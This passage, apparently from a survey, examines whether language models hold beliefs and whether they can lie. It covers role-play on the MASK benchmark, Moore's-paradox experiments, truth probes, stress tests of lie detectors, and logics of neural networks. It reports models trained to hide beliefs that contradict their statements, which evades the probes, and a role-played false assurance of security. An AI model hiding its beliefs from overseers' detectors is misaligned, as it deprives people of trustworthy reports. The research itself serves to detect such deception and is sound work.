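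In other cases the model may be playing a role. One prompt in the MASK honesty benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, where there has been an incident it could easily cover up. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but added narration about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. After MASK prompts like this, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop role-playing. An actor who says false things on stage doesn't intend the audience to believe them, so if Gemini was doing something similar, its answer doesn't meet the intention clause in the definition of lying.

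The two cases differ in how the model responds to a challenge, which is some evidence that one involves belief and the other doesn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a consistently deceptive model would also stay in character when challenged. The model's answers to questions that don't mention its name are more informative. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, this should also affect, for example, which company it says to contact about a fault.

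### Who the believer is

It may also be wrong to say that "Gemini" believes anything. The same weights serve a huge number of conversations at once, and what the model says can differ greatly between them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several candidates for the entity that has the beliefs:

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The weights and the design of the network | It behaves too differently in different conversations for one set of beliefs to predict |
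| A physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation may move between data centres, and one chip may handle many conversations |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | The believer changes if the service switches to another model halfway through |
| A thread | The whole conversation, including any such switches | The models involved may represent the conversation differently |
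| A persona | A stable character, such as the helpful assistant | Many of the characters a model plays are too fleeting to identify again |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours threads, and speaks of "quasi-beliefs" to avoid assuming that they have genuine minds. Jonathan Birch thinks none of these candidates lasts through a conversation, because only the transcript connects one step to the next. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom reads the last one's notes.

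In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two copies of a model are exact duplicates, unlike two doctors. They also argue that the character we talk to isn't inside the model, because the user and the model create it together. This would have an odd consequence for lying, since the hearer would help determine what the speaker believes.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how the network works. While a model processes a conversation, it stores vectors for the earlier tokens, and attention uses them at every later step. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the new line, which ended in "starving rabbit". Another copy of the same model can rebuild these vectors almost exactly from the transcript, but a different model would compute its own and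 might represent "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer virtual instances to threads, but they take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across all of them. The persona can change abruptly within a conversation when a user tricks the model into dropping its usual behavior, and the same persona can appear in many conversations.

Whether a model counts as consistent depends on whether the believer is the trained model or each chat has its own. Filbry and colleagues found far more incoherent probabilities across separate chats than within a single one. If the trained model is the believer, it often violates the laws of probability. But if each chat has its own believer, answers from separate chats can conflict without making any believer inconsistent.

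Smolin and Wilder measured how much such believers differ. They had two models reason about each case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece did. So conversations with the same model share many but not all of their beliefs.

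For a statement to be a lie, the entity that makes it must also be the one that has the belief. The safest approach is to copy the conversation up to the moment of the statement and ask a different question in each copy. This avoids comparing two believers, but it doesn't help if the model would lie in every copy.

### Moore's paradox and what an assertion reveals

It may be raining although Robin doesn't believe it. But Robin can't sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed this in the 1940s, and explained it by saying that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe it. In KD45, axioms 4 and D prevent Robin from even believing the sentence, since she would have to believe both that she believes it is raining and that she doesn't.

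Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models understand the paradox. They built sentences of this form from 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed". Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Paraphrasing the sentences didn't make the models accept them more often. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark makes sense because reading aloud isn't asserting. The models' acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it, while their acceptance of ordinary sentences rose much less.

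The models might get these answers by working out what Robin must believe to speak as she does, or they might have learned a rule about such sentences. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each. They then gave the model the sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. A listener who relies on her own idea of how people speak should consider only situations in which she would expect the sentence.

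As speakers, most of the models followed the norm that one should assert only what one believes. For instance, Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't help believing that it isn't. The models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and most ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". As listeners, however, they often accepted her situation as an explanation of that sentence. With reasoning on, models in each family accepted 27 to 58 percent of the situations in which they didn't predict that Robin would say it. With reasoning off, they accepted 2 to 34 percent. The written reasoning often cited Moore or a rule about assertion, which suggests that the models were recalling Moore's paradox rather than reasoning about Robin.

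The mismatch may be less serious than it looks. A listener has to explain such a strange sentence somehow, and could reasonably guess that the speaker is afraid of heights, even without having expected someone with that fear to say it. The study's only proprietary model was Claude Haiku 5.5, so the largest commercial models might do better.

Even a perfect result would be only limited evidence about models' own beliefs, because all the questions are about Robin. A model can know that people should assert only what they believe without following this norm itself. If it has learned that "p, but I don't believe that p" is absurd, it will avoid writing it whether or not it has checked what it believes. For the same reason, we learn little when a model says "p" and then confirms that it believes p.

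An assertion is evidence of belief to the extent that it predicts something else the model does. By this standard, the probabilities that the strongest models wrote in Smolin and Wilder's experiments are good evidence of belief, in a setting where the models had nothing to gain by misreporting them. When a model may have a reason to deceive, we need evidence other than another statement to the same listener. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write software or use tools, because such models can act against what they say. If a coding agent reports that its program works but then keeps repairing the part that fails without being asked, the repairs are better evidence of what it believes than the report.

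## Reading belief from activations

A deceptive model may give the same false answer in every context, in which case its behavior won't reveal what it believes, but its activations might. Researchers can train a probe on the model's activations for statements they know to be true or false, then give the model a new statement and treat the probe's output, "true" or "false", as the model's belief about it.

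The training labels record which statements are true, not which ones the model believes, and these differ wherever the model is mistaken, so predicting the labels isn't enough to show that a probe detects belief. Researchers hope that the model internally marks sentences as true or false, and that reading this mark is the easiest way to predict the labels. If so, the probe's output should match what the model believes even when the model is wrong or lying. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a model can separate true from false statements in its early and middle layers and still answer wrongly, for example because its training data was biased or because it has learned to lie.

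### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) used a small neural network as their probe and trained it on labelled statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) used a simpler method. They averaged the activations for true and false statements separately and took the line between the two averages as the direction of truth.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe whose outputs for the two fit together logically. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, write out the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. If the probe gives the statement q and its negation q′, the loss is

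(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The first term penalizes incoherence, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision.

| q | q′ | Incoherence | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gives 0.9 to both a sentence and its negation does worst, roughly in line with axiom D, which rules out believing both. But the loss also penalizes 0.5 for both, which is a good answer for someone like Zoe, who has no idea whether there is a dog in the yard. Training therefore pushes the probe to attribute a belief one way or the other on every sentence, so it can't distinguish a liar, who believes that what they say is false, from a bullshitter, who has no belief either way.

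Coherence is also too easy to achieve. For any possible world, real or imaginary, a probe that outputs 1 for the sentences true in that world and 0 for the rest has a loss of exactly 0. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as another property that could pass such a test without being what the model believes.

### Four criteria and the axioms

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

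| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest counterpart in doxastic logic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer | T, which KD45 omits, weakened to a tendency |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs are consistent or obey the laws of probability, survive rewording, and extend to compound sentences | D, K, necessitation and closure under equivalence |
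| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for every subject | None, though the logic assumes it by using one B for all sentences |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | None |

Axioms 4 and 5 correspond to none of the criteria. A model could satisfy all four and have no beliefs about its own beliefs.

Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a system trained on much of the internet. We can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", on which we would most like to know a model's opinion. Even on settled questions, truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

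Uniformity would let us decode beliefs on those unsettled questions, but the evidence for it is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that even affirmative and negated statements about cities had different truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to separate correct from incorrect answers on one task fail on others. However, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements and used them to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Filtering raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent. The wrong answers that passed the filter aren't necessarily the probe's mistakes, because the model may have believed some of them.

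Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking how the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

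### The word "not"

The early probes failed a simple test of coherence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method also failed to generalize. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to Levinstein and Herrmann's summary, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*.

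Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024). On their account, the activation for a statement is roughly

a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general direction of truth, while the contribution of t_P changes sign when a statement is negated. True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn that direction. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, the dot product is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. A classifier that uses both directions was 94 percent accurate on simple statements.

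Bao and colleagues argue that weak models, rather than the probes, cause the problem. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. A probe passed if it was more likely than not to score a random true statement above a random false one.

| Model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
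| Llama 2 13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

The trend supports them, although any result better than chance counts as a pass. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse with "or" on three of the topics. So the failure on negation doesn't carry over to stronger models, but Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection still applies, because a property like "most people accept this" is also coherent under negation. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture a mixture of objective truth and widely accepted belief.

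### Believed, disbelieved and suspended

A probe with only two outputs, "true" and "false", can't represent a model that neither believes nor disbelieves a statement. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a probe with a third output, "neither". They applied it to 12 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some concerned invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". For each new statement, the probe gives a probability for each output, and the statement counts as believed, disbelieved or suspended depending on which is largest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probe classified 628 statements about cities as believed and 584 as suspended.

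They then asked how well each belief fits with the others. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. Following the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, they call a belief P stable if it remains probable enough when we suppose any other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve. The graded stability of P is the share of such statements for which

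Pr(P given x) > t

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. Across models and subjects, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, which is low for threshold belief. Another probe estimated Pr(P given x). It was trained on sentences of the form "Given x, P", each labelled "neither" if x was false and with P's label otherwise. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines.

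These probabilities are coherent if a single distribution could produce the ones for P, for x and for "Given x, P". Writing T, F and N for "true", "false" and "neither", this requires four things:

- T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)
- F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)
- F(x) ≤ N(given x, P)
- N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

At most 0.21 percent of the pairs for any model and subject satisfied all four conditions. The test is very strict, so this result is less damning than it sounds. T(given x, P), F(given x, P) and N(given x, P) add up to 1, and their upper limits add up to 1 + F(x). So if x has a 1 percent chance of being false, the probabilities for "Given x, P" must match those for P to within one percentage point, and separately trained probes will rarely agree so closely. Dies and colleagues also measured how far each pair was from the nearest coherent probabilities. The typical distance was 1.5 percentage points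 per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words.

So the probabilities are nearly coherent on average. But the same conditions make the stability scores harder to interpret. In a coherent system, supposing x can lower the probability of P by at most F(x). If P has a probability of 0.95, supposing x can bring it below a threshold of 0.5 only if x has at least a 45 percent chance of being false. So when a confident belief gets a low stability score, incoherence in the probes' outputs is likely to be at least part of the cause.

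The test also covers only two statements at a time, and a set of statements can pass for every pair but still be impossible as a whole. For example, any two of three coins can land differently, but all three can't differ. Dies and colleagues also probed sentences of the form "x and P" and got different probabilities than for "P and x", which violates closure under equivalence. Stability scores computed from those sentences were much closer to 1, so the scores depend heavily on the method.

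The link to behavior is more encouraging, though weak. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs with nearly equal probability but different stability and had the model judge each statement true or false. They then challenged it three times with remarks like "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" and measured how much the probability of its original answer moved in either direction. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the difference was typically only one to three percentage points. Its 95 percent confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations and was entirely negative in one, where the more stable beliefs moved more. The 36 results also aren't independent, since related models judged the same statements. Still, the probes' training didn't guarantee any connection with how models respond to a doubtful user, so even a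 small one is some evidence that the probes detect more than the labels.

### Whether decoded beliefs cause answers

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models use such information. They gave models a false claim and a question, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat. Who manufactured Infiniti QX?" (The answer is Nissan.) The models reasoned in writing before answering.

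They had the model decode its own activations instead of training a probe. They took a vector from the reasoning, inserted it in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Nissan, they counted "Nissan" as present in that vector. The dominance of a belief is the share of vectors in which it is present. The table gives the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one.

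| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Attributes the false answer to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Asserts the false answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributes the false answer to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the measure doesn't depend only on which words are in the prompt. To test whether dominance affects the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a vector encoding the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the activations during reasoning. They did this for both answers, in both models, on factual questions and on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The balance between the answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, compared with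 the 50 percent expected by chance.

This is evidence that the activations influence the answer, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. Success required only a shift in the odds, not a different answer, and a vector that encodes "Fiat" may only make the word "Fiat" more likely. The decoded content is also a concept, while Bφ needs a whole sentence for φ. A better test would be to amplify the "Fiat" vector and then ask which country the manufacturer is headquartered in. If the model answered "Italy", the change would have spread to a consequence, as a change of belief should.

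Other results suggest that models may not use the information that probes decode. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) used probes to decode probabilities from models that chose among options and learned from feedback. Errors in the decoded probabilities did not predict errors in the models' choices.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested something close to introspection. They showed a model 30 questions, each labeled from 1 to 3 for how dominant a certain belief had been in the model's activations. Without explaining the labels, they then had the model predict them for new questions. Gemma scored between 39 and 48 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent. Llama scored between 46 and 54 percent on factual questions but hardly beat chance on pronouns. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's activations on factual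 questions, without changing the text, Gemma reported high dominance of that answer on 47 percent of questions, up from 17 percent. So Gemma has some access to its own states, though far less than axioms 4 and 5 require.

### Scoring a belief set against the axioms

We can combine these methods into a test of how closely a network fits KD45.

1. Choose basic sentences p, q and so on from several subjects, including some about invented things. For each, write negations, compounds such as "if p then q", and the sentences "I believe that p" and "I don't believe that p". The negations should vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses "Water contains no hydrogen atoms" as well as "Water is not composed of hydrogen and oxygen", so that a probe can't rely on the word "not".
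2. Train a probe with three outputs on separate statements. Fix the layer and the threshold before looking at any test results.
3. Run the probe on all the test sentences in the same context, and list those that count as believed. This list is the belief set.
4. Count how often the belief set satisfies each axiom.

| Axiom | Score |
|---|---|
| D | Of all pairs p and ¬p, the share that are not both in the set |
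| K | Where p and "if p then q" are in the set, the share of cases where q is too |
| Necessitation | The share of simple logical truths in the set |
| 4 | Where p is in the set, the share of cases where "I believe that p" is too |
| 5 | Where p is not in the set, the share of cases where "I don't believe that p" is |

The scores are informative only together. An empty set never violates D or K, but it contains no logical truths. A set of all the sentences scores perfectly on everything except D. One could get more test sentences from the constraints that Richardson and colleagues generate from databases of facts, such as the rule that a thing can't belong to two exclusive categories.

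Coherent credences can still get a low score for K, because threshold belief can break closure even when the credences are coherent. We should therefore score the probabilities too. Hess and Levine define the incoherence of a set of credences as its distance from the nearest coherent set. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to p, 0.8 to q and 0.6 to "p and q". The credences in p and q add up to 1.7, so coherence requires a credence of at least 0.7 in "p and q". If we measure distance by squared differences, the nearest coherent credences are about 0.87, 0.77 and 0.63, and the incoherence is 3 × 0.033², or about 0.003. The method works for any number of sentences, so it can detect conflicts that a test of pairs would miss.

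The introspection scores need a control. In most texts, "I believe that Paris is in France" is as acceptable as "Paris is in France", so the model might score perfectly on axiom 4 only because the probe is insensitive to the first three words. Sentences like "Ptolemy believed that the Earth orbits the Sun", which is false although its last part is true, can test for this. The invented cities are useful for axiom 5, because a model with no belief about whether Norminsk is in Jamoates should represent "I don't believe that Norminsk is in Jamoates" as true.

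### Labels and thresholds

The most serious objection to this protocol is that the beliefs a probe finds may come from the researcher's labels rather than from the model. A set of true sentences is always consistent, and whatever follows from true sentences is true. So a probe that has learned to reproduce the researcher's labels will score well on D and K, even if the model has no beliefs. In Dies and colleagues' study, the probes found between 615 and 644 beliefs about cities in each of the 12 models, although the largest has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. All 12 models may know where the cities are, but we would see the same result if the probes had only learned to reproduce the labels.

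The results also depend on the threshold for belief. Dies and colleagues count a statement as believed if "true" is the most probable of the three classes, so a probability of 0.36 can be enough. If they had required 0.9, the belief sets would be smaller and probably more consistent. Raising the threshold until hardly anything is left can make a belief set consistent, so it would be better to report the scores for a range of thresholds.

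Some controls rule out the crudest version of the objection, that probes create a direction of truth from the labels alone. Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained the same probes on its activations. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, compared with a perfect 1.0 for the trained model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which uses "belief state" for an ideal forecaster's probabilities about a hidden process, checks its probes against shuffled and random targets. These controls show that the activations carry some information related to the labels, but that information may not be about belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

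To separate belief from truth, we have to look at cases where they differ, for example by studying a probe's errors. Suppose a probe misclassifies 10 percent of the statements in a test. If the errors are noise, it should also misclassify about 10 percent of the negations of the misclassified statements. If the errors reflect false beliefs, it should misclassify most of those negations. A probe that only detects how often two names occur together would fail this check, because it would give a statement and its negation the same output.

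Another way is to give the model beliefs that contradict the labels. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, then fine-tuned copies of the model, each to accept one of four descriptions of a world and reject the others. The direction stayed fixed, so the new beliefs could not have influenced it. In all 12 testable cases, negated claims from the accepted world moved towards falsity and negated claims from the rejected worlds moved towards truth. This is the best evidence so far that such a probe can track the model's beliefs instead of the facts.

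A probe may be tracking what the model is about to say. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe at the start of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. The probe's output changed with the answer the model kept. We would expect this if the answer expressed the model's belief, but also if the probe detected only the answer.

Conversations where the model says false things should help to decide between these, and probes do much worse on them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the falsehoods, especially when comparing true and false answers by the same character. Some may have been detecting the character instead. However, if the believer is the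 persona, as Beckmann and Butlin think it may be, a probe that tracks the conspiracy theorist's views isn't wrong about belief.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, avoided this ambiguity by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements, and checking that the beliefs appeared in their chains of thought and carried over to new tasks. Activation probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. The only detector that remained strong was a judge that read the chain of thought, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

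## Neural networks as models of a logic

Researchers use probes to look for beliefs in a network by experiment. In neural network semantics, some logicians instead start by deciding which neurons stand for which sentences, and then prove that the network's behavior obeys the rules of a particular logic. This approach needs no labelled statements, and its proofs cover whole classes of networks.

### Birds and penguins

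The simplest artificial neurons are either on or off. A neuron turns on when the weights of its connections from active neurons add up to at least some threshold, and a negative weight makes this harder. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) describes some systems from the 1990s that gave each basic sentence its own neuron. In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (1991), Balkenius and Gärdenfors used patterns of activity over many neurons instead. To find out what follows from a pattern A in a network, we hold A's neurons on and let activity spread until nothing changes. "If A, then normally B" is true of the network if all of B's neurons are on at the end.

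Conclusions of this kind can disappear when we add a premise, which never happens in classical logic. Leitgeb, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, gives an example with four neurons. Neuron n1 turns on n2 and n3, but n4 blocks the connection from n1 to n2. The sentences stand for these sets of neurons:

| Sentence | Neurons |
|---|---|
| It is a bird | n1 |
| It flies | n1, n2 |
| It has wings | n1, n3 |
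| It is a penguin | n1, n4 |
| It doesn't fly | n3, n4 |

A conjunction has the neurons of both its parts, and a negation has the neurons that the original sentence lacks. All sentences also share a neuron that is always on. The network believes a sentence when all of the sentence's neurons are on.

If we turn on n1, activity spreads to n2 and n3, and the network believes that the bird flies and has wings. If we turn on n1 and n4, n3 comes on but n2 stays off, and the network believes that the penguin has wings and doesn't fly.

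Leitgeb distinguishes these passing beliefs about a particular animal from "normic" beliefs such as "normal birds fly", which depend on the network's connections and don't change from one input to the next. He proves that the normic beliefs of networks without loops obey a known set of rules. For example, if birds normally fly and normally have wings, then birds with wings normally fly. Conversely, for any consistent set of conditionals that obeys the rules, there is a network with exactly those normic beliefs. Networks with loops can violate the rules. Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe one where A normally implies B and B normally implies A, but A and B have different consequences.

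### Learning about penguins from orcas

The connections in Leitgeb's network are fixed. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, add a simple form of learning, in which a connection gets stronger whenever the neurons at both ends are active together. Their example has eight neurons:

- Input neuron a is on for birds and b for black-and-white animals, while c, d and e pick out orcas, zebras and pandas.
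- Neuron f gets input from a with weight 1.
- Neuron g gets input from b with weight −2, and from c, d and e with weight 3 each.
- Neuron h, which stands for "flies", gets input from f with weight 2 and from g with weight −2.

The threshold is 1 and all other weights are 0. A penguin turns on a and b. At first f comes on, g stays off and h gets 2, so the network wrongly classifies penguins as able to fly.

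The next inputs are an orca, a zebra and a panda. The orca turns on b and c, so g gets 3 − 2 = 1 and comes on. Learning adds 1 to the weight from b to g for each of the three animals, which raises it from −2 to 1. A penguin now turns on both f and g, so h gets 2 − 2 = 0 and the network no longer classifies penguins as flying. It still classifies ordinary birds as flying, but it fails to do so for magpies, because they turn on the same two input neurons as penguins.

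By Kisby and colleagues' own definition of negation, the network has only stopped concluding that penguins fly, although they say it has learned that penguins do not fly. "Doesn't fly" stands for every neuron except h, and c, d and e are off when the network sees a penguin, so the network has no belief either way. Leitgeb's network, in contrast, believes that the penguin doesn't fly. If both networks could talk and told us that the penguin flies, Leitgeb's would meet the belief condition for lying, and Kisby and colleagues' would meet the condition for bullshit.

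### The logic of Hebbian learning

In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* (2024), the same researchers study what happens when a network repeats this kind of learning until more repetitions make no difference. They assume that neurons are on or off, that extra input never turns a neuron off, that enough input always turns it on, that there are no loops, and that every neuron connects to all neurons in all later layers. The penguin network qualifies if we add connections of weight 0 from the input neurons to h. Their logic has three operators:

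| Operator | Reading | Meaning in the network |
|---|---|---|
| K | The agent knows φ | ¬K¬φ stands for all neurons that one can reach from φ's neurons along connections |
| T | Typically φ | ¬T¬φ stands for all neurons that come on when φ's neurons are held on |
| [φ]ψ | After the agent learns φ, ψ | ψ, evaluated in the network after repeated learning on φ |

Write Reach(S) for the neurons one can reach from a set S, including S itself, and Prop(S) for those that are on after activity has spread from S. After the network has fully learned A, the neurons that B turns on are

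Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))),

with everything calculated in the network as it was before learning. Here ∪ combines two sets and ∩ takes what they share.

Suppose the penguin network is trained repeatedly on the orca alone. The orca turns on b, c and g, and the penguin originally turns on a, b, f and h, so they share b. The nodes reachable from b are f, g and h, and only g is also in the orca's pattern. After learning, a penguin therefore has the effect that a, b and g together had before, and h stays off. An ordinary bird turns on a, f and h, none of which the orca turns on, so learning about orcas can't affect the network's conclusions about ordinary birds.

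In the logic, this result becomes a set of reduction axioms, which move [φ] inwards until it disappears. Learning makes no difference to basic sentences, and [φ] passes straight through "not", "and" and K. The only complicated axiom is the one for T:

[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ)))

With these reduction axioms, we can translate any sentence about the network after learning into one about the network before learning. Adding them to a complete set of axioms for K and T would therefore give a complete logic of this kind of learning. Kisby and colleagues leave open whether their axioms for K and T are complete.

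Since learning affects only the operator T, Kisby and colleagues interpret learning as a change in what the agent finds plausible. It can't change what the agent "knows", because K depends only on which neurons are connected, and Hebbian learning never adds or removes a connection. Logicians had already studied "plausibility upgrades", in which an agent who hears some news re-ranks the possible worlds by plausibility. The comparison between these upgrades and Hebbian learning is suggestive but loose, and Kisby and colleagues don't work out the exact relationship.

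### Weights as conditionals

In *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics for a deep neural network model*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) interpret multilayer perceptrons, which are layered networks whose neurons can output any number in a range such as 0 to 1. They had earlier worked with Gliozzi on a similar interpretation of self-organising maps, another type of network. Each neuron k becomes a concept Cₖ, and each connection from j to k becomes the conditional "typical Cₖs are Cⱼs", with the same weight as the connection. In the penguin network, the connections from f and g to h become "typical flyers are fs" with weight 2 and "typical flyers are gs" with weight −2.

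How typical an input x is of Cₖ depends on the sum

Wₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · yⱼ(x),

where wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to k and yⱼ(x) is the output of neuron j. After learning, an ordinary bird scores 2 as a flyer and a penguin scores 0.

Neuron k computes this same sum, then applies its activation function to get its output. If that function is strictly increasing and its values are above 0 and at most 1, the neuron's outputs rank inputs exactly as the conditionals do. A weaker version of the result covers functions that never decrease. So the conditionals are true of the network, but mainly because they restate its weights. They don't determine its outputs, since networks with the same weights and different increasing activation functions give the same conditionals.

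Giordano and Theseider Dupré suggest we could read a neuron's output as a degree of belief that the input falls under a concept. This works for single concepts but not for compound ones. In the fuzzy logic they use for probabilities, "not" subtracts the value from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two values. If the output for "bird" is 0.5, "a bird and not a bird" also gets 0.5, although a coherent degree of belief in this contradiction would be 0. Giordano and Theseider Dupré leave open whether a properly probabilistic reading would fit the network in a deeper sense.

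### Fibring

El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2025), in *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*, connect networks with modal logic more directly. Fibring combines modal logics, each with its own worlds, by adding rules for jumping from a world in one model to a world in another. Networks can be combined similarly. One network's activations determine a second network's weights and input, and the first then uses the second's output in the rest of its computation.

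In their models, the worlds are vectors in the network, and two worlds are accessible from each other when the remaining layers give the same output for both. They prove that for each such combined network there is a formula that is true at an input's world exactly when the network classifies that input as true.

The result covers some transformers, but only encoders, which classify tokens instead of predicting the next one. It assumes that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens, whereas language models normally spread it over many. It also needs a different formula for each text length and each position in the text. The core of each formula is a list of all the inputs that the first network accepts on its own, and this list resembles the arbitrary lists of beliefs in the logics of explicit belief.

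El Harzli and colleagues don't interpret the accessibility relation between worlds as belief, and it would represent belief poorly. Every world is accessible from itself, because every vector gives the same output as itself. So if □ meant "the network believes", the network could never believe anything false.

### Why closure returns

In Leitgeb's networks, beliefs are closed under logical consequence. He requires that whenever ψ follows from φ, φ's neurons include all of ψ's, so a network that believes φ also believes ψ. Because a conjunction has the neurons of both its parts, a network that believes φ and "if φ then ψ" believes their conjunction, and therefore ψ. The network believes logical truths in every state, since their only neuron is one that is always on. A network that believed a contradiction would believe everything, because a contradiction's neurons include every neuron in the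 network.

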